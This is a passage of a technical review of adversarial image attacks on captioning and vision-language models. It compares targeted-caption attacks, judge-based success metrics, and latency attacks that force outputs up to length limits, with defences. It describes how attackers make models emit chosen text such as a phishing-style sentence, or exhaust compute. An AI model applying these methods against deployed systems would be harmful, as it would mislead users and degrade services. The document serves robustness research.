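Chen and colleagues' margin loss succeeded 95.8% of the time in their own tests and 65.9% of the time when Xu and colleagues re-ran it. The table gives results from the re-run for four attacks on the same checkpoint, with perturbation sizes doubled to match Chen and colleagues' pixel scale.

| Attack in the re-run | Exact success | Mean $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, bare logits | 52.3% | 3.04 |
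| Show-and-Fool, margin loss | 65.9% | 3.48 |
| EM | 71.3% | 4.70 |
| SVM | 50.0% | 9.57 |

The original attack succeeded more often, even though its average size was only 2.213. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from $c$, the weight on the attack's loss. Chen and colleagues started each image at $c = 1$ and multiplied $c$ by ten until the attack worked, then searched for a smaller value that still worked. Xu and colleagues used one fixed weight, apparently equivalent to $c = 1$, so their re-run resembles only the first step of that search.

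The averages also cover different images. Chen and colleagues averaged over successful attacks only, after the search had reduced the noise where it could, while Xu and colleagues averaged over all attempts. Requiring a margin of 10,000 in the re-run probably also increased the noise.

Neither figure is the captioner's true failure rate. The 95.8% comes from a search with no upper limit on perturbation size, and the perturbations in attempts that still failed at $c = 10{,}000$ averaged 23.31. Without a limit, an attacker can always reach 100% by replacing the picture with the photograph the target caption came from. The 65.9% depends on an arbitrary choice of weight. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, Xu and colleagues raised the EM attack's success rate from 1.2% to 99.6% by changing only the weight, which also raised the average perturbation size from 0.54 to 17.27 on Chen and colleagues' scale.

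A more meaningful figure would be the share of images for which some perturbation below a stated size produces the target. Any attack gives a lower bound on that share, and a curve of success rate against perturbation size would let readers compare attacks fairly. The re-run also doesn't show which attack is best, because EM beat the margin loss by 5.5 points but used perturbations that were 35% larger. Xu and colleagues warned against drawing a clear conclusion.

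EM looks even better with partial credit. Its failed captions had about 60% of the target's words in place, compared with 39% for the margin loss, as calculated from the reported averages.

### Do the images fool other captioners?

Chen and colleagues called their perturbed images "highly transferable", while Xu and colleagues found "poor transferability" between captioners, with the exact target appearing in 0% to 2.3% of cases. Each description is consistent with the data in its own paper.

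To test whether an attack transferred from one model to another, Chen and colleagues required only that the second model's caption be similar to the target. They took adversarial images that had produced the exact target on Show-and-Tell, gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell and compared the new captions with the target. Two captioners rarely describe even an unaltered photograph in the same words, so Chen and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' captions of clean images were, as a natural upper limit for transfer.

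| Attack on Show-and-Tell | Mean $L_2$ size | BLEU-4 against the clean image's caption | BLEU-4 against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability loss, $c = 10$ | 2.43 | 0.280 | 0.101 |
| Log-probability loss, $c = 100$ | 4.61 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| Log-probability loss, $c = 1{,}000$ | 10.88 | 0.095 | 0.207 |
| Margin loss, $\kappa = 10$, $c = 1{,}000$ | 21.78 | 0.066 | 0.245 |

The ceiling is about 0.35. Chen and colleagues called the attack "highly transferable" because they considered its score of 0.245 close to the last row. But unrelated captions also score above zero. If they score roughly 0.066, the attack covered 63% of the distance from that score to the ceiling. The same calculation gives 63% for BLEU-1 and 64% for METEOR. This is substantial transfer, but "highly transferable" seems too strong.

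Part of the disagreement comes from perturbation size. In Xu and colleagues' transfers from Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell, the average size was between 7.2 and 7.6 on Chen and colleagues' scale, about a third of the size in the last row. For complete captions, the EM attack minimises the log-probability loss, so the relevant rows are those with sizes of 4.61 and 10.88. Going by those rows, the BLEU-4 score against the target would be between 0.14 and 0.21, well below the ceiling. But the score doesn't depend on size alone, since Chen and colleagues reached 0.198 with perturbations of only 4.47 when they used the margin loss at $\kappa = 1$ and $c = 1{,}000$.

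The rest of the difference comes from how success was measured. Chen and colleagues printed the cat in the bathroom sink as an example of successful transfer, with a perturbation of size 12.81. Xu and colleagues would have recorded it as a failure with a precision of 0.25. Their transferred captions had precisions of 0.18 to 0.30, mostly no better than the baseline of about 0.2, but a measure that gives this example 0.25 can easily miss a transferred meaning. Xu and colleagues also didn't report how often two captioners agree exactly on a clean image. If that happens for only a few percent of images, an exact transfer rate of 2% is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems.

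The two studies also used different models. Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the encoder in both captioners, with different weights after fine-tuning. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used Inception-v3 for Show-and-Tell and ResNet-101 for Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, so some of their perturbations probably had to work on a different type of encoder. Sharing an encoder type doesn't guarantee transfer, since 2.3% of the EM attack's images transferred from Show-Attend-and-Tell to SCST but only 0.1% transferred in the other direction.

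### Changed answers and delivered targets

Many recent studies of vision-language models score attacks by the meaning of the generated description instead of its wording. This still leaves open whether any change in meaning counts as success or whether the new description must match the attacker's target.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports the two rates separately. M-Attack, the crop-matching method mentioned earlier, fooled the model UniDiffuser on 73.3% of images but reached the target on only 23.1%. On another model the rates were 29.8% and 4.4%. The choice of measure also affects how attacks rank. The attack MF-it had a higher average CLIP similarity to the target than the attack OPS (0.665 vs. 0.635) but reached the target on fewer images (48.2% vs. 52.3%).

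*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) found a far larger gap between changing a model's answer and making it contain the attacker's target. The experiment compared four open models' answers to clean images with their answers to perturbed versions, giving 6,615 pairs. The text changed measurably in 66.4% of the pairs, but only 0.756% contained any trace of the target, and only two answers contained it word for word. A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, so the other models' answers nearly always did. Liu and Lao argued that a single success rate hides the difference between these outcomes. Their attack was also poorly suited to producing exact words, because it passed the target through a pretrained noise generator that partly erased the details. The 0.756% is therefore weak evidence of what an attack optimised directly for each photograph could do.

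An attack can also change the answer by making it vague. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, which introduced M-Attack, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined earlier attacks that had failed to produce their targets. On Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of the responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Most of these would presumably count as successes if the only criterion were that the answer changed.

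Some attackers want most of the description to stay the same. *VIP* (2025) tries to hide an object in one region of an image. It asks the model whether the object is present and uses sentence encoders to compare the captions before and after the attack. High similarity is a sign of success, since it means the caption still describes the background.

### Language models as judges

Researchers often have another language model compare the descriptions. Shahgir and colleagues asked each attacked model for one sentence about the perturbed image and one about the target image. A judge model rated their similarity from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. Because both sentences come from the same model, the best achievable result isn't limited by differences in style between captioners, as it was in Chen and colleagues' transfer test.

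The judge's prompt also appears in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), and it instructs the judge to ignore phrasing and minor details. Texts with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective score 0.5 to 0.7, and unrelated texts score at most 0.2. By this rubric, the cat in the bathroom sink should score 0.8 or more and the surfer close to zero. The dog probably belongs between 0.3 and 0.5, the range for texts with the same theme but different descriptions. A judge that followed the rubric would rank the paraphrase above the one-word error, as the keyword test does, but it would also pass an output that got the main subject right and much of the scene wrong.

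The judge rarely counts an unrelated description as a success. When Shahgir and colleagues tested AnyAttack, an older attack that had almost no effect in their set-up, the judge counted only 0.3% to 1.2% of its attempts as successes. This baseline is much lower than the 0.2 for precision by position.

The threshold is a bigger problem. Shahgir and colleagues gave 36,000 pairs of captions to two judges, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.116 higher on average. A constant shift in scores doesn't affect the correlation, but it can change how many attacks count as successful under a fixed threshold. For the same attack on six open models, the success rate was 72.6% with one judge and 82.4% with the other. On ObjectNet photographs, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%.

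Comparisons between attacks varied less with the choice of judge. Starting the attack from a trained generator's output raised the mean score by 0.029 with one judge and 0.028 with the other, but the success rate rose by 3.7 points with Qwen and 2.9 with GPT-6.1 Terra.

Evidence on how well automated judges agree with people comes mostly from related tasks. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated 200 captions using the judge's rubric. The rank correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.816 for descriptions of sound and 0.732 for descriptions of the video. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 among four judges and 0.82 with people, but those people rated how appropriate the judge's decisions were, which is a weaker test than scoring the answers independently. Most of the disagreements came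 from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

An earlier test was less favourable. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to decide whether verbs described 100 images. Both accepted more verbs than human annotators did, and the two models differed considerably from each other.

None of these checks used captions of attacked images, which can be vague, ungrammatical or a mixture of two scenes. Liu and Lao checked their judge on such answers, but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, although they described the check as calibration against a human labeller. The two models' agreement on whether the target had appeared was 0.77 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This doesn't show that people would agree with the judge, because two models can be too lenient in the same cases.

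### A fair comparison with a classifier

Testing whether a captioner is harder to attack than a classifier would require holding four things constant. The most obvious is perturbation size, measured with the same norm and pixel scale on images of the same resolution. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier used larger perturbations on average than the attack on captions. This doesn't show that the captioner needed less noise, because they required a margin of 10 from the classifier attack and only 1 from the caption attack, and searched for the best $c$ only in the caption attack.

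A fair comparison also gives both attacks the same amount of computation, including retries. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of steps from 300 to 600 raised one attack's success from 61.6% to 66.8%. For a captioner, an equal number of steps does not guarantee equal running time, because each step also runs the decoder.

The targets for the classifier and the captioner should be equally difficult. One way to do this is to draw pairs of photographs and use each model's output for the second photograph as its target for the first. The classifier's label and the captioner's sentence would then come from the same picture, and each would be an output that the model can produce. The choice of pictures matters a great deal, as the 19-point drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet with the Qwen judge shows.

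When comparing attacks on captioning models with attacks on classifiers, the hardest condition to match is how strictly success is defined. A label usually names one thing, so the closest equivalent to producing a target label is producing a caption that names the same thing. Requiring an exact caption is stricter because every word must be right. Even an attack that gets each of eleven words right 99% of the time would produce the whole caption only about 90% of the time.

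One could keep exact match as the criterion and compare the captioner with a model that has the same encoder and vocabulary size but assigns eleven separate labels to an image, all of which must be right. Both models would then make the same number of choices, and the main remaining difference would be the dependence between the words.

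## Can the dependence between words work in the attacker's favour?

Each word of a caption influences the words after it, so an attacker who changes one decisive word can also change the rest of the sentence. Suppose a captioner describes a photograph as "A man riding a horse on a beach" and the attacker wants "A man riding a wave on a surfboard". The table gives an invented probability $p$ for each word of the target caption, given the unaltered photograph and the target's preceding words (teacher forcing). The last column is $1-p$, the rate at which the log-probability loss falls as that word's logit rises.

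| Target word | Probability $p$ | Loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| man | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| riding | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| wave | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| on | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| surfboard | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

"Wave" accounts for 83% of the total loss. Every other target word already has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding produces the whole target once "wave" becomes more probable than "horse", as long as the perturbation leaves the other probabilities roughly unchanged. If the model gave the image eight unrelated labels, the attacker would have to change "horse" and "beach" separately. Keyword attacks benefit from the same effect because the model generates the rest of the sentence.

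This works only if the earlier words guide the decoder more than the picture does. Tanti and colleagues found evidence of this in recurrent captioners, which were about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image. But the picture still has some influence. When Xu and colleagues forced "riding" into the caption of a bathroom, one result was "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom". The forced word led to a boat, but the caption then returned to the room. The man on the wave might likewise end up "on a beach".

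The prefix also helps only with words that fit it. If the attacker wants the last word to be "sofa", which has a probability of 0.0001 there, its logit must rise by 9.1 relative to that of "surfboard". By comparison, the logit gap between "wave" and "horse" is only 4.5 if "horse" has a probability of 0.9.

### Attacking the words the model is unsure of

An attacker who will accept any wrong description can look for positions where a small push changes the word. One guide is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

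$$H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k) \ln p_t(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. With 10,000 words, it reaches its maximum of 9.2 when they are all equally probable. If four words have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position, the entropy is 0.17 and the attacker must close a logit gap of 4.6 to change the word. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the gap is 0.29.

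Earlier attacks of this kind perturbed the image to raise the entropy at every position. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that about 20% of positions, those with the highest entropy, disproportionately affected the text that vision-language models generated afterwards. Attacking only these positions damaged the meaning of the output about as much as attacking every position.

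At first, He and colleagues also claimed "substantially smaller budgets" for their attack. In the revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), they claimed only that it optimises fewer positions. This claim is narrower because an attack on fewer words may still change the pixels just as much.

*Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) applies a similar idea to training, using perturbed images to make a model explore different lines of reasoning. The method ignores the lowest-entropy tokens because they mostly complete a sentence's grammar and perturbing them achieves little.

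The result for 20% of positions is consistent with the argument that a few words redirect the rest, but doesn't prove it. A perturbation aimed at a few positions also changes the image features the decoder uses at every other position, so it could change the remaining 80% of words directly, without the influence of earlier words. One could test this by keeping the perturbed image, restoring the original words at the uncertain positions and letting the model continue from them. If the later words also returned to the original, the changed words must have caused most of the later changes.

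Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which words are worth attacking. If "road" and "street" each have a probability of 0.5, a tiny perturbation can change the word, but the meaning stays the same. If one word has a probability of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is high (3.8 nats), but the attacker has to close a logit gap of 6.2 to change the word. An attacker can change the meaning most easily where the second most likely word is almost as likely as the first and describes something different.

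### When the target starts like the original caption

Most captions start with "A", and in the table the loss has almost no gradient at that word because the model already writes it. A target caption therefore gives little gradient at any opening words it shares with the original.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, ran into this while designing a defence. They wanted to find the parts of an image responsible for an attack, and computing the gradient for only the first generated token would have been cheap. But suppose the target's first token $t_1$ is also the one the model writes for the clean image. They proved that, for the features $e_j$ of any part of the image,

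$$\nabla_{e_j} \log P(t_1 \mid x_{\text{adv}}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log P(t_1 \mid x_{\text{clean}}) + O(\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation. The gradient mostly shows what makes the word probable in the ordinary way, and so provides little information about the attack.

The equation follows from the model's smoothness and would hold for any fixed token. The last term may also be large in practice, since adversarial attacks work because small pixel changes can have large effects. The more basic reason for the weak gradient is the factor $1-p$.

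A shared opening effectively shortens the target, because the attack only has to start changing the caption at the first word that differs. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" first differs from the original caption at the fifth word, while "A surfer on a wave" differs at the second. But a later change can be harder to make, because in a captioner such as Show-and-Tell the image has less influence on late words, and a long shared prefix may make the original next word almost certain. This suggests that a good target first differs where the model's prediction is uncertain, then continues as the decoder normally would after the new word.

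### Making the model keep writing

An attacker can make a captioning model do more computation by making its output longer. An ordinary classifier doesn't allow this, because it performs the same calculation whichever label it outputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes exceptions in its survey. For example, some networks stop early on easy images, and an attacker can make them run to the end.

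A captioner runs its decoder once per token, so delaying the stop token increases the computation. Gao and colleagues found that the energy use and response time of vision-language models rise roughly linearly with output length. If a model samples its tokens at random and the stop token has a probability of 0.1 at every step, the output averages 10 tokens. Lowering that probability to 0.01 raises the average to 100. For a 90% chance of reaching 1,024 tokens, the attacker must lower it to about 0.0001.

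The first attacks of this kind suppressed the stop token and also disrupted the words before it. In the case where NICGSlowDown worked best, it increased decoder calls by 484%, and Chen and colleagues measured response times that were 199% longer on a CPU and 290% longer on a GPU. (The paper's abstract gives 484% as the increase in latency.) Ordinary attacks designed to make the output wrong increased decoder calls by at most 87%, and sometimes reduced them. NICGSlowDown's long captions were also wrong, with BLEU scores 69% to 100% lower than on clean images.

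The 484% increase probably reflects the 60-word limit on caption length. The increase stayed at exactly 483.86% when Chen and colleagues varied the weight of one loss term over a hundredfold range, as would be expected if every attacked caption reached the limit.

Gao and colleagues tested each part of their Verbose Images attack on BLIP-2, which normally wrote about 9 tokens for an MSCOCO image. Suppressing the stop token produced 119 tokens. Flattening the word probabilities, with no stop-token term in the loss, produced 140, and all three losses together produced 227. This is good evidence that making BLIP-2 less likely to follow its original sentence lengthened the output.

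The headline figure for MSCOCO is captions 7.87 times the normal length, but the results varied widely between models. BLIP's captions became 32 times as long and InstructBLIP's only 2.2 times as long. The longer captions also described more things that were not in the image. For BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 11% to 80%.

### Loops that sustain themselves

Later attackers used the dependence that earlier attacks had tried to break. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observed in *LingoLoop Attack* that repetitive output tends to continue until it reaches the length limit. Whereas Gao and colleagues had made the hidden states of the generated tokens more varied, Fu and colleagues shrank them, which made the output less varied and pushed the model into a loop.

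They also used grammar to decide where to suppress the stop token. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was much more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective, so they weighted the loss by how often the model stopped after each part of speech. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the model wrote an average of 1,020 tokens for MSCOCO images, out of a maximum of 1,024, compared with 395 under the Verbose Images attack and 67 without an attack.

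Grammar explains only a small part of this gain. In a test on 100 images, suppressing the stop token equally at every position gave an average of 844 tokens, compared with 328 for Verbose Images. Weighting by part of speech raised the average to 927. Adding the loss that promotes loops raised it to 964, and adding momentum to the optimiser raised it to the full 1,024. On this model, an attacker could get very long outputs without deliberately breaking the dependence between words.

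Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, raised a different objection to the earlier attacks, which compute a gradient along the model's current output even though changing the image will change the context that later words depend on. Output length also isn't differentiable, so they used reinforcement learning to search for a text prompt that made the language model write as much as possible. They then perturbed the image until its features resembled the prompt's embeddings, which required gradients through only the encoder and the connector.

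Three of their four models reached the limit of 1,024 tokens on every image, and the fourth averaged 1,014. They report increases in length ranging from 6.48 times on Qwen2-VL to 121.9 times on BLIP-2. Both models wrote exactly 1,024 tokens under attack, so the difference comes entirely from their normal outputs, which averaged 158 and 8.4 tokens respectively. When an attack reaches the limit, the increase depends on the limit and the model's normal output length, so it is a poor measure of how hard the model was to attack.

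The decoding procedure also affects output length. Verbose Images produced 933 tokens on BLIP-2 in this comparison, about four times as many as in Gao and colleagues' own test. Luo and colleagues ran the attack for 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 and set a higher length limit, but they also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding never picks a stop token with a probability of 0.01 if another token is more probable, whereas random sampling will usually pick it within a few hundred tokens.

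### Using only the length of the answer

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lengthens outputs without access to gradients or probabilities. The attack places coloured patches on up to 5% of the image and counts the tokens in each finished response. It keeps the patches that produce the longest responses, then recombines and alters them. A second stage makes the patches fainter while keeping the response long, but they may still be visible.

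Response times for MSCOCO images rose by 47% on LLaVA, 48% on BLIP-Large, 142% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 293% on InternVL3-8B. InternVL3-8B's responses averaged 1,022 tokens, just under the limit. The share of repeated four-token phrases rose from 8% to 66% on that model, but only from 0.4% to 2.9% on LLaVA, whose responses still became 45% longer. Loops evidently help produce the longest outputs, but responses can also grow without them.

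Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial models with at most 500 queries each. Responses became 81.5% longer on GPT-5, 42.4% longer on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37.6% longer on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Response times roughly doubled on all three. Larger models needed more queries to reach the length limit, from an average of 312 for the smallest version of Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, to 1,093 for the version with 32 billion.

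### Limiting the damage

The simplest defence is to lower the maximum output length. Gu and colleagues treat this as one case of a "work budget", a cap on the work a computationally heavy stage may accept. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends stopping a calculation once its energy use or response time passes a threshold, which returns an error but keeps the system running.

A cap on length works well for short captions, but it has to be high enough not to cut off legitimate long ones. The longest training caption in Chen and colleagues' data had 53 words, far more than a typical caption, so they set their limit at 60. A general-purpose model needs a much higher limit because users sometimes want long answers. The harm from a slower response also depends on the rest of the system. Gu and colleagues point out that the same slowdown can be harmless when there is time to spare, or serious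 when delayed requests pile up and hold back other users.

Defenders can also penalise repeated words, but Fu and colleagues' attack still reached 1,024 tokens under every penalty they tried, up to 1.15. It reached the same length when they banned the model from repeating any pair of tokens, so the long output did not depend on repeating the same text exactly. The ban also tripled the length of responses to clean images, from 68 to 207 tokens, presumably because the model had to find roundabout wording.

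Xing and colleagues used a stronger penalty of 1.2, which shortened attacked responses by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. But it also changed 94 of 100 responses to clean images on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. Stopping the model once it began to repeat itself shortened attacked responses by only 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3. Compressing, blurring or otherwise transforming the image reduced the attack's added length on Qwen3-VL from 111% to between 45% and 68%.

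Filters that look for suspicious prompts offer little help here, because the prompt in an image attack can be an ordinary request for a description. Even in text attacks, simple filters fail when the prompt is fluent, reports *SHIELD* (2026), which describes a system that screens text prompts for requests designed to exhaust a language model.

### Any wrong sentence or one particular sentence

Suppose a perturbation gives the attacker an independent 20% chance of controlling the word at each of eleven positions. The attacker then has a 91% chance of changing at least one word, but only about a 2 in 100 million chance of getting all eleven right. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that assigned eleven unrelated labels, so this gap doesn't come from the dependence between words.

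Dependence between words can help an attacker who wants any false description, because one wrong word can lead the decoder to write several more. With unrelated labels, one wrong label leaves the others correct. When the attacker wants a particular sentence, the effect depends on how often its words occur together. After "wave", the attacker can get "surfboard" with almost no extra effort, but "sofa" is harder because the two words rarely occur together. An attacker can avoid such combinations when many false sentences would do, but not when the target requires exact words late in the caption.

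Making a model's response longer is even easier than making it give a false description. Xing and colleagues tried random patches on Qwen3-VL and kept those that gave the longest responses. This alone raised the average length from about 400 tokens to 730.

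## Does the difficulty persist in today's vision-language models?

Most of the evidence that captioners are hard to control comes from models with recurrent decoders. Current vision-language models use a transformer language model instead. It still generates one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, but it processes a known sentence differently, which removes one of the obstacles to attacking Show-and-Tell.

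### Every target word in one pass

An LSTM has to read a target caption in order, because each hidden state is an input to the next. In a transformer, each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and earlier tokens. The attacker can therefore append the whole target caption to the image and prompt and get the logits for every position in a single forward pass. A mask hides later words from each position, so the logits are the same as if the model had written the preceding words itself. Zhang and colleagues computed the forced-sentence loss on Qwen3-VL this way.

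At the position that predicts word $t$, one attention head outputs

$$o_t = \sum_{i \in \text{image}} A_{ti} v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} A_{tj} v_j + \sum_{k < t} A_{tk} v_k$$

where each $v$ is a vector computed from one token and the weights $A$ sum to one. The first sum connects every word directly to the image. The fiftieth word's gradient can reach the image through the same number of layers as the first word's, whereas in Show-and-Tell it would have to pass through fifty recurrent Jacobians. OpenFlamingo has a variant of this design, with separate layers in which the words attend to the image features.

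As in Show-Attend-and-Tell, the attention weight scales the effect of a pixel change along this route, so a word that attends mostly to text may still respond weakly to the image. Adding images to the prompt gives the attacker more pixels to change. Schlarmann and Hein also tested OpenFlamingo with four example images in the prompt. At a limit of 1/255, perturbing only the image to be described produced "Please reset your password" in 53% of attempts, and perturbing all five images produced it in 86%.

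The parallel calculation requires a known prefix, so an attacker without a target sentence still faces the old problem. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided it when the goal was to make responses longer. They used a fixed filler text of 128 tokens as the prefix, instead of repeatedly decoding the model's current response, and lowered the stop token's probability throughout the filler. When they removed the filler for the test, InternVL-2.5 wrote more than 6,000 tokens on average at a limit of 8/255, even in reply to questions that the attack had not used. A guessed prefix is good enough for lengthening responses, but it would not be for producing a keyword that has to fit the words before it.

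The teacher-forced gradient is already exact for a fixed target, so Wang, Liu and colleagues are mistaken to describe teacher forcing as an efficient alternative to an exact gradient. They say an exact gradient would require backpropagating through the model's own decoding.

### An argument from a failed attack

In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the older claim for vision-language models. They argued that the probability of a target sentence is much more complex to optimise than a classifier's single output distribution because it is a "deep, iteratively computed conditional probability distribution". As evidence, they cited the failure of projected gradient descent to control LLaVA's output precisely. They blamed this failure on local optima and on the projection step, which they said makes the gradient discontinuous.

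Their own method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel. It also replaces the projection with a smooth function. If $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest pixel values that the size limit allows, the perturbed image is

$$x' = x_{\min} + s(z)\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

where $s$ is the logistic function. The attacker adjusts $z$, which can take any value, and the image never leaves the permitted range. This is close to what Chen and colleagues did in 2017, when they combined Adam with the tanh function, a rescaled version of the logistic function. (As printed, VMA's update would lower the target's probability, so the program presumably minimises the negative log-probability.)

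Wang, Wang and colleagues combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences into 500 test cases for each of four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. They report an average success rate of 90.25%, although the rates in their table average 90.75%. The attack succeeded most often on LLaVA, at 94.4%, and just under 90% of the time on each of the other three. The rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

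GPT-4o judged whether each response showed that the target had manipulated it, and an exact match was not required. The 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the control over each token that Wang, Wang and colleagues claimed. Their printed examples are more impressive. In one, all four models captioned a picture of boiling pasta "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

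The success of VMA doesn't support the argument about iterated distributions. VMA optimises the same probability as the attack that failed, so the sentence can't explain why only VMA succeeded. The explanation involving projection is also doubtful, because projected gradient descent clips the image after computing the gradient and never differentiates through the clipping. Wang, Wang and colleagues also reported the failure without a success rate, so readers can't tell how complete it was.

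### Projected gradient descent on the same models

Other attackers had already succeeded with projected gradient descent. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo with Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (*Image Hijacks*, 2023) used projected gradient descent to make a version of LLaVA output a fixed sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026) ran Auto-PGD for 10,000 steps on LLaVA-1.5, using 25 MSCOCO images with three target captions each. The success rate was close to 100% at limits of both 4/255 and 8/255.

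Wang, Liu and colleagues compared plain projected gradient descent (PGD) with VMA. They drew 100 harmless image-question pairs from each of the VLGuard and VQAv2 datasets. The five target responses ranged from "None." to a 17-word sentence. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and only an exact match counted as a success.

| Model | VLGuard: PGD | VLGuard: VMA | VQAv2: PGD | VQAv2: VMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
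| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.8% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 85.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

Projected gradient descent worked about two thirds of the time on LLaVA, although it was said to have failed on that model. Averaged over the four models, VMA did 23 points better than projected gradient descent on VLGuard and 8 points worse on VQAv2. Some of these averages have a reported spread of more than 25 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

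The step size probably explains much of the trouble. Wang, Liu and colleagues plotted the loss for five samples and found that with a fixed step it fell at first, then began to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps, with the attack alternating between success and failure. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves a pixel by a full step even when the gradient is tiny. If the best value is 0.3 of a step away, the pixel overshoots by 0.7 of a step, comes back, and overshoots again. Dividing the step size by ten every 100 steps reduced the oscillation. Without this schedule, their own attack's success rate on InternVL-2.5 fell from 100% to 90%.

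Adam has a similar effect, because its steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing sign. Five samples are limited evidence, but the explanation also fits the high success rates of Auto-PGD. The explanation has little to do with sentences, since a fixed step size also causes trouble when attacking classifiers, the task for which researchers developed Auto-PGD.

These models get far more protection from a change of encoder than from the way they generate text. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with the hardened encoder FARE resisted some targeted attacks at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255. An encoder trained on perturbed images and their captions at a much larger scale suppressed the attacks at both limits, although the language model still wrote its captions one token at a time.

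Malik and colleagues also tried to train LLaVA's language model and connector to withstand attacks while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average CIDEr score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest untargeted attack was zero. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5.

### Targets of up to 100 words

Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that VMA has more difficulty with longer targets. Schlarmann and Hein's results also suggest this, but their two targets differed in content as well as length.

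Wang, Liu and colleagues varied the length more systematically. They attacked InternVL-2.5 with lists of 20 to 100 unrelated words, such as "apple chair river happy walk blue window". When the model was asked the question used in the attack, the success rate stayed above 90% for lists of up to 60 words. The rate declined for longer lists, though some attacks still succeeded at 100 words.

A success rate of 90% for 60 words corresponds to about 99.8% for each word, given that the words before it are right. The language model didn't help the attacker, because "apple chair" doesn't make "river" any more likely. In a recurrent captioner without attention, the gradient from the sixtieth word would also have had to pass through a very long chain of Jacobians.

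However, these experiments allowed large perturbations. The default limit was 16/255, sixteen times the limit at which attacks with Schlarmann and Hein's eight-word target succeeded only 4% of the time. The decline beyond 60 words also doesn't show that dependence between the words is the cause, since unrelated labels would also get harder to produce as their number grew.

### The question the attacker doesn't choose

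The captioners of 2017 received only an image. A vision-language model also receives a question or instruction, which affects the probability of every word in the response. The attacker can choose the target response, but the user writes the question, which is in effect an unknown prefix to the target. Teacher forcing can't remove this unknown, and the guarantee for greedy decoding applies only to the question used in the attack.

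Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3-VL show that this problem arises even when the target is very short. Their forced-sentence attack had a one-word target, the name of an object, so there was almost no dependence between target words. Yet at a limit of 4/255, while 24% of image pairs showed complete replacement, in another 44% the model confirmed that the new object was present but failed to name it as the main object or to deny that the original one was there.

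The stopping rule probably partly explains why raising the limit to 16/255 didn't help. Zhang and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the target ranked first at every position under teacher forcing, because further optimisation made the model's language worse. Each step changed a pixel by at most 0.5/255, so an attack that met the condition within eight steps would have produced the same image at either limit.

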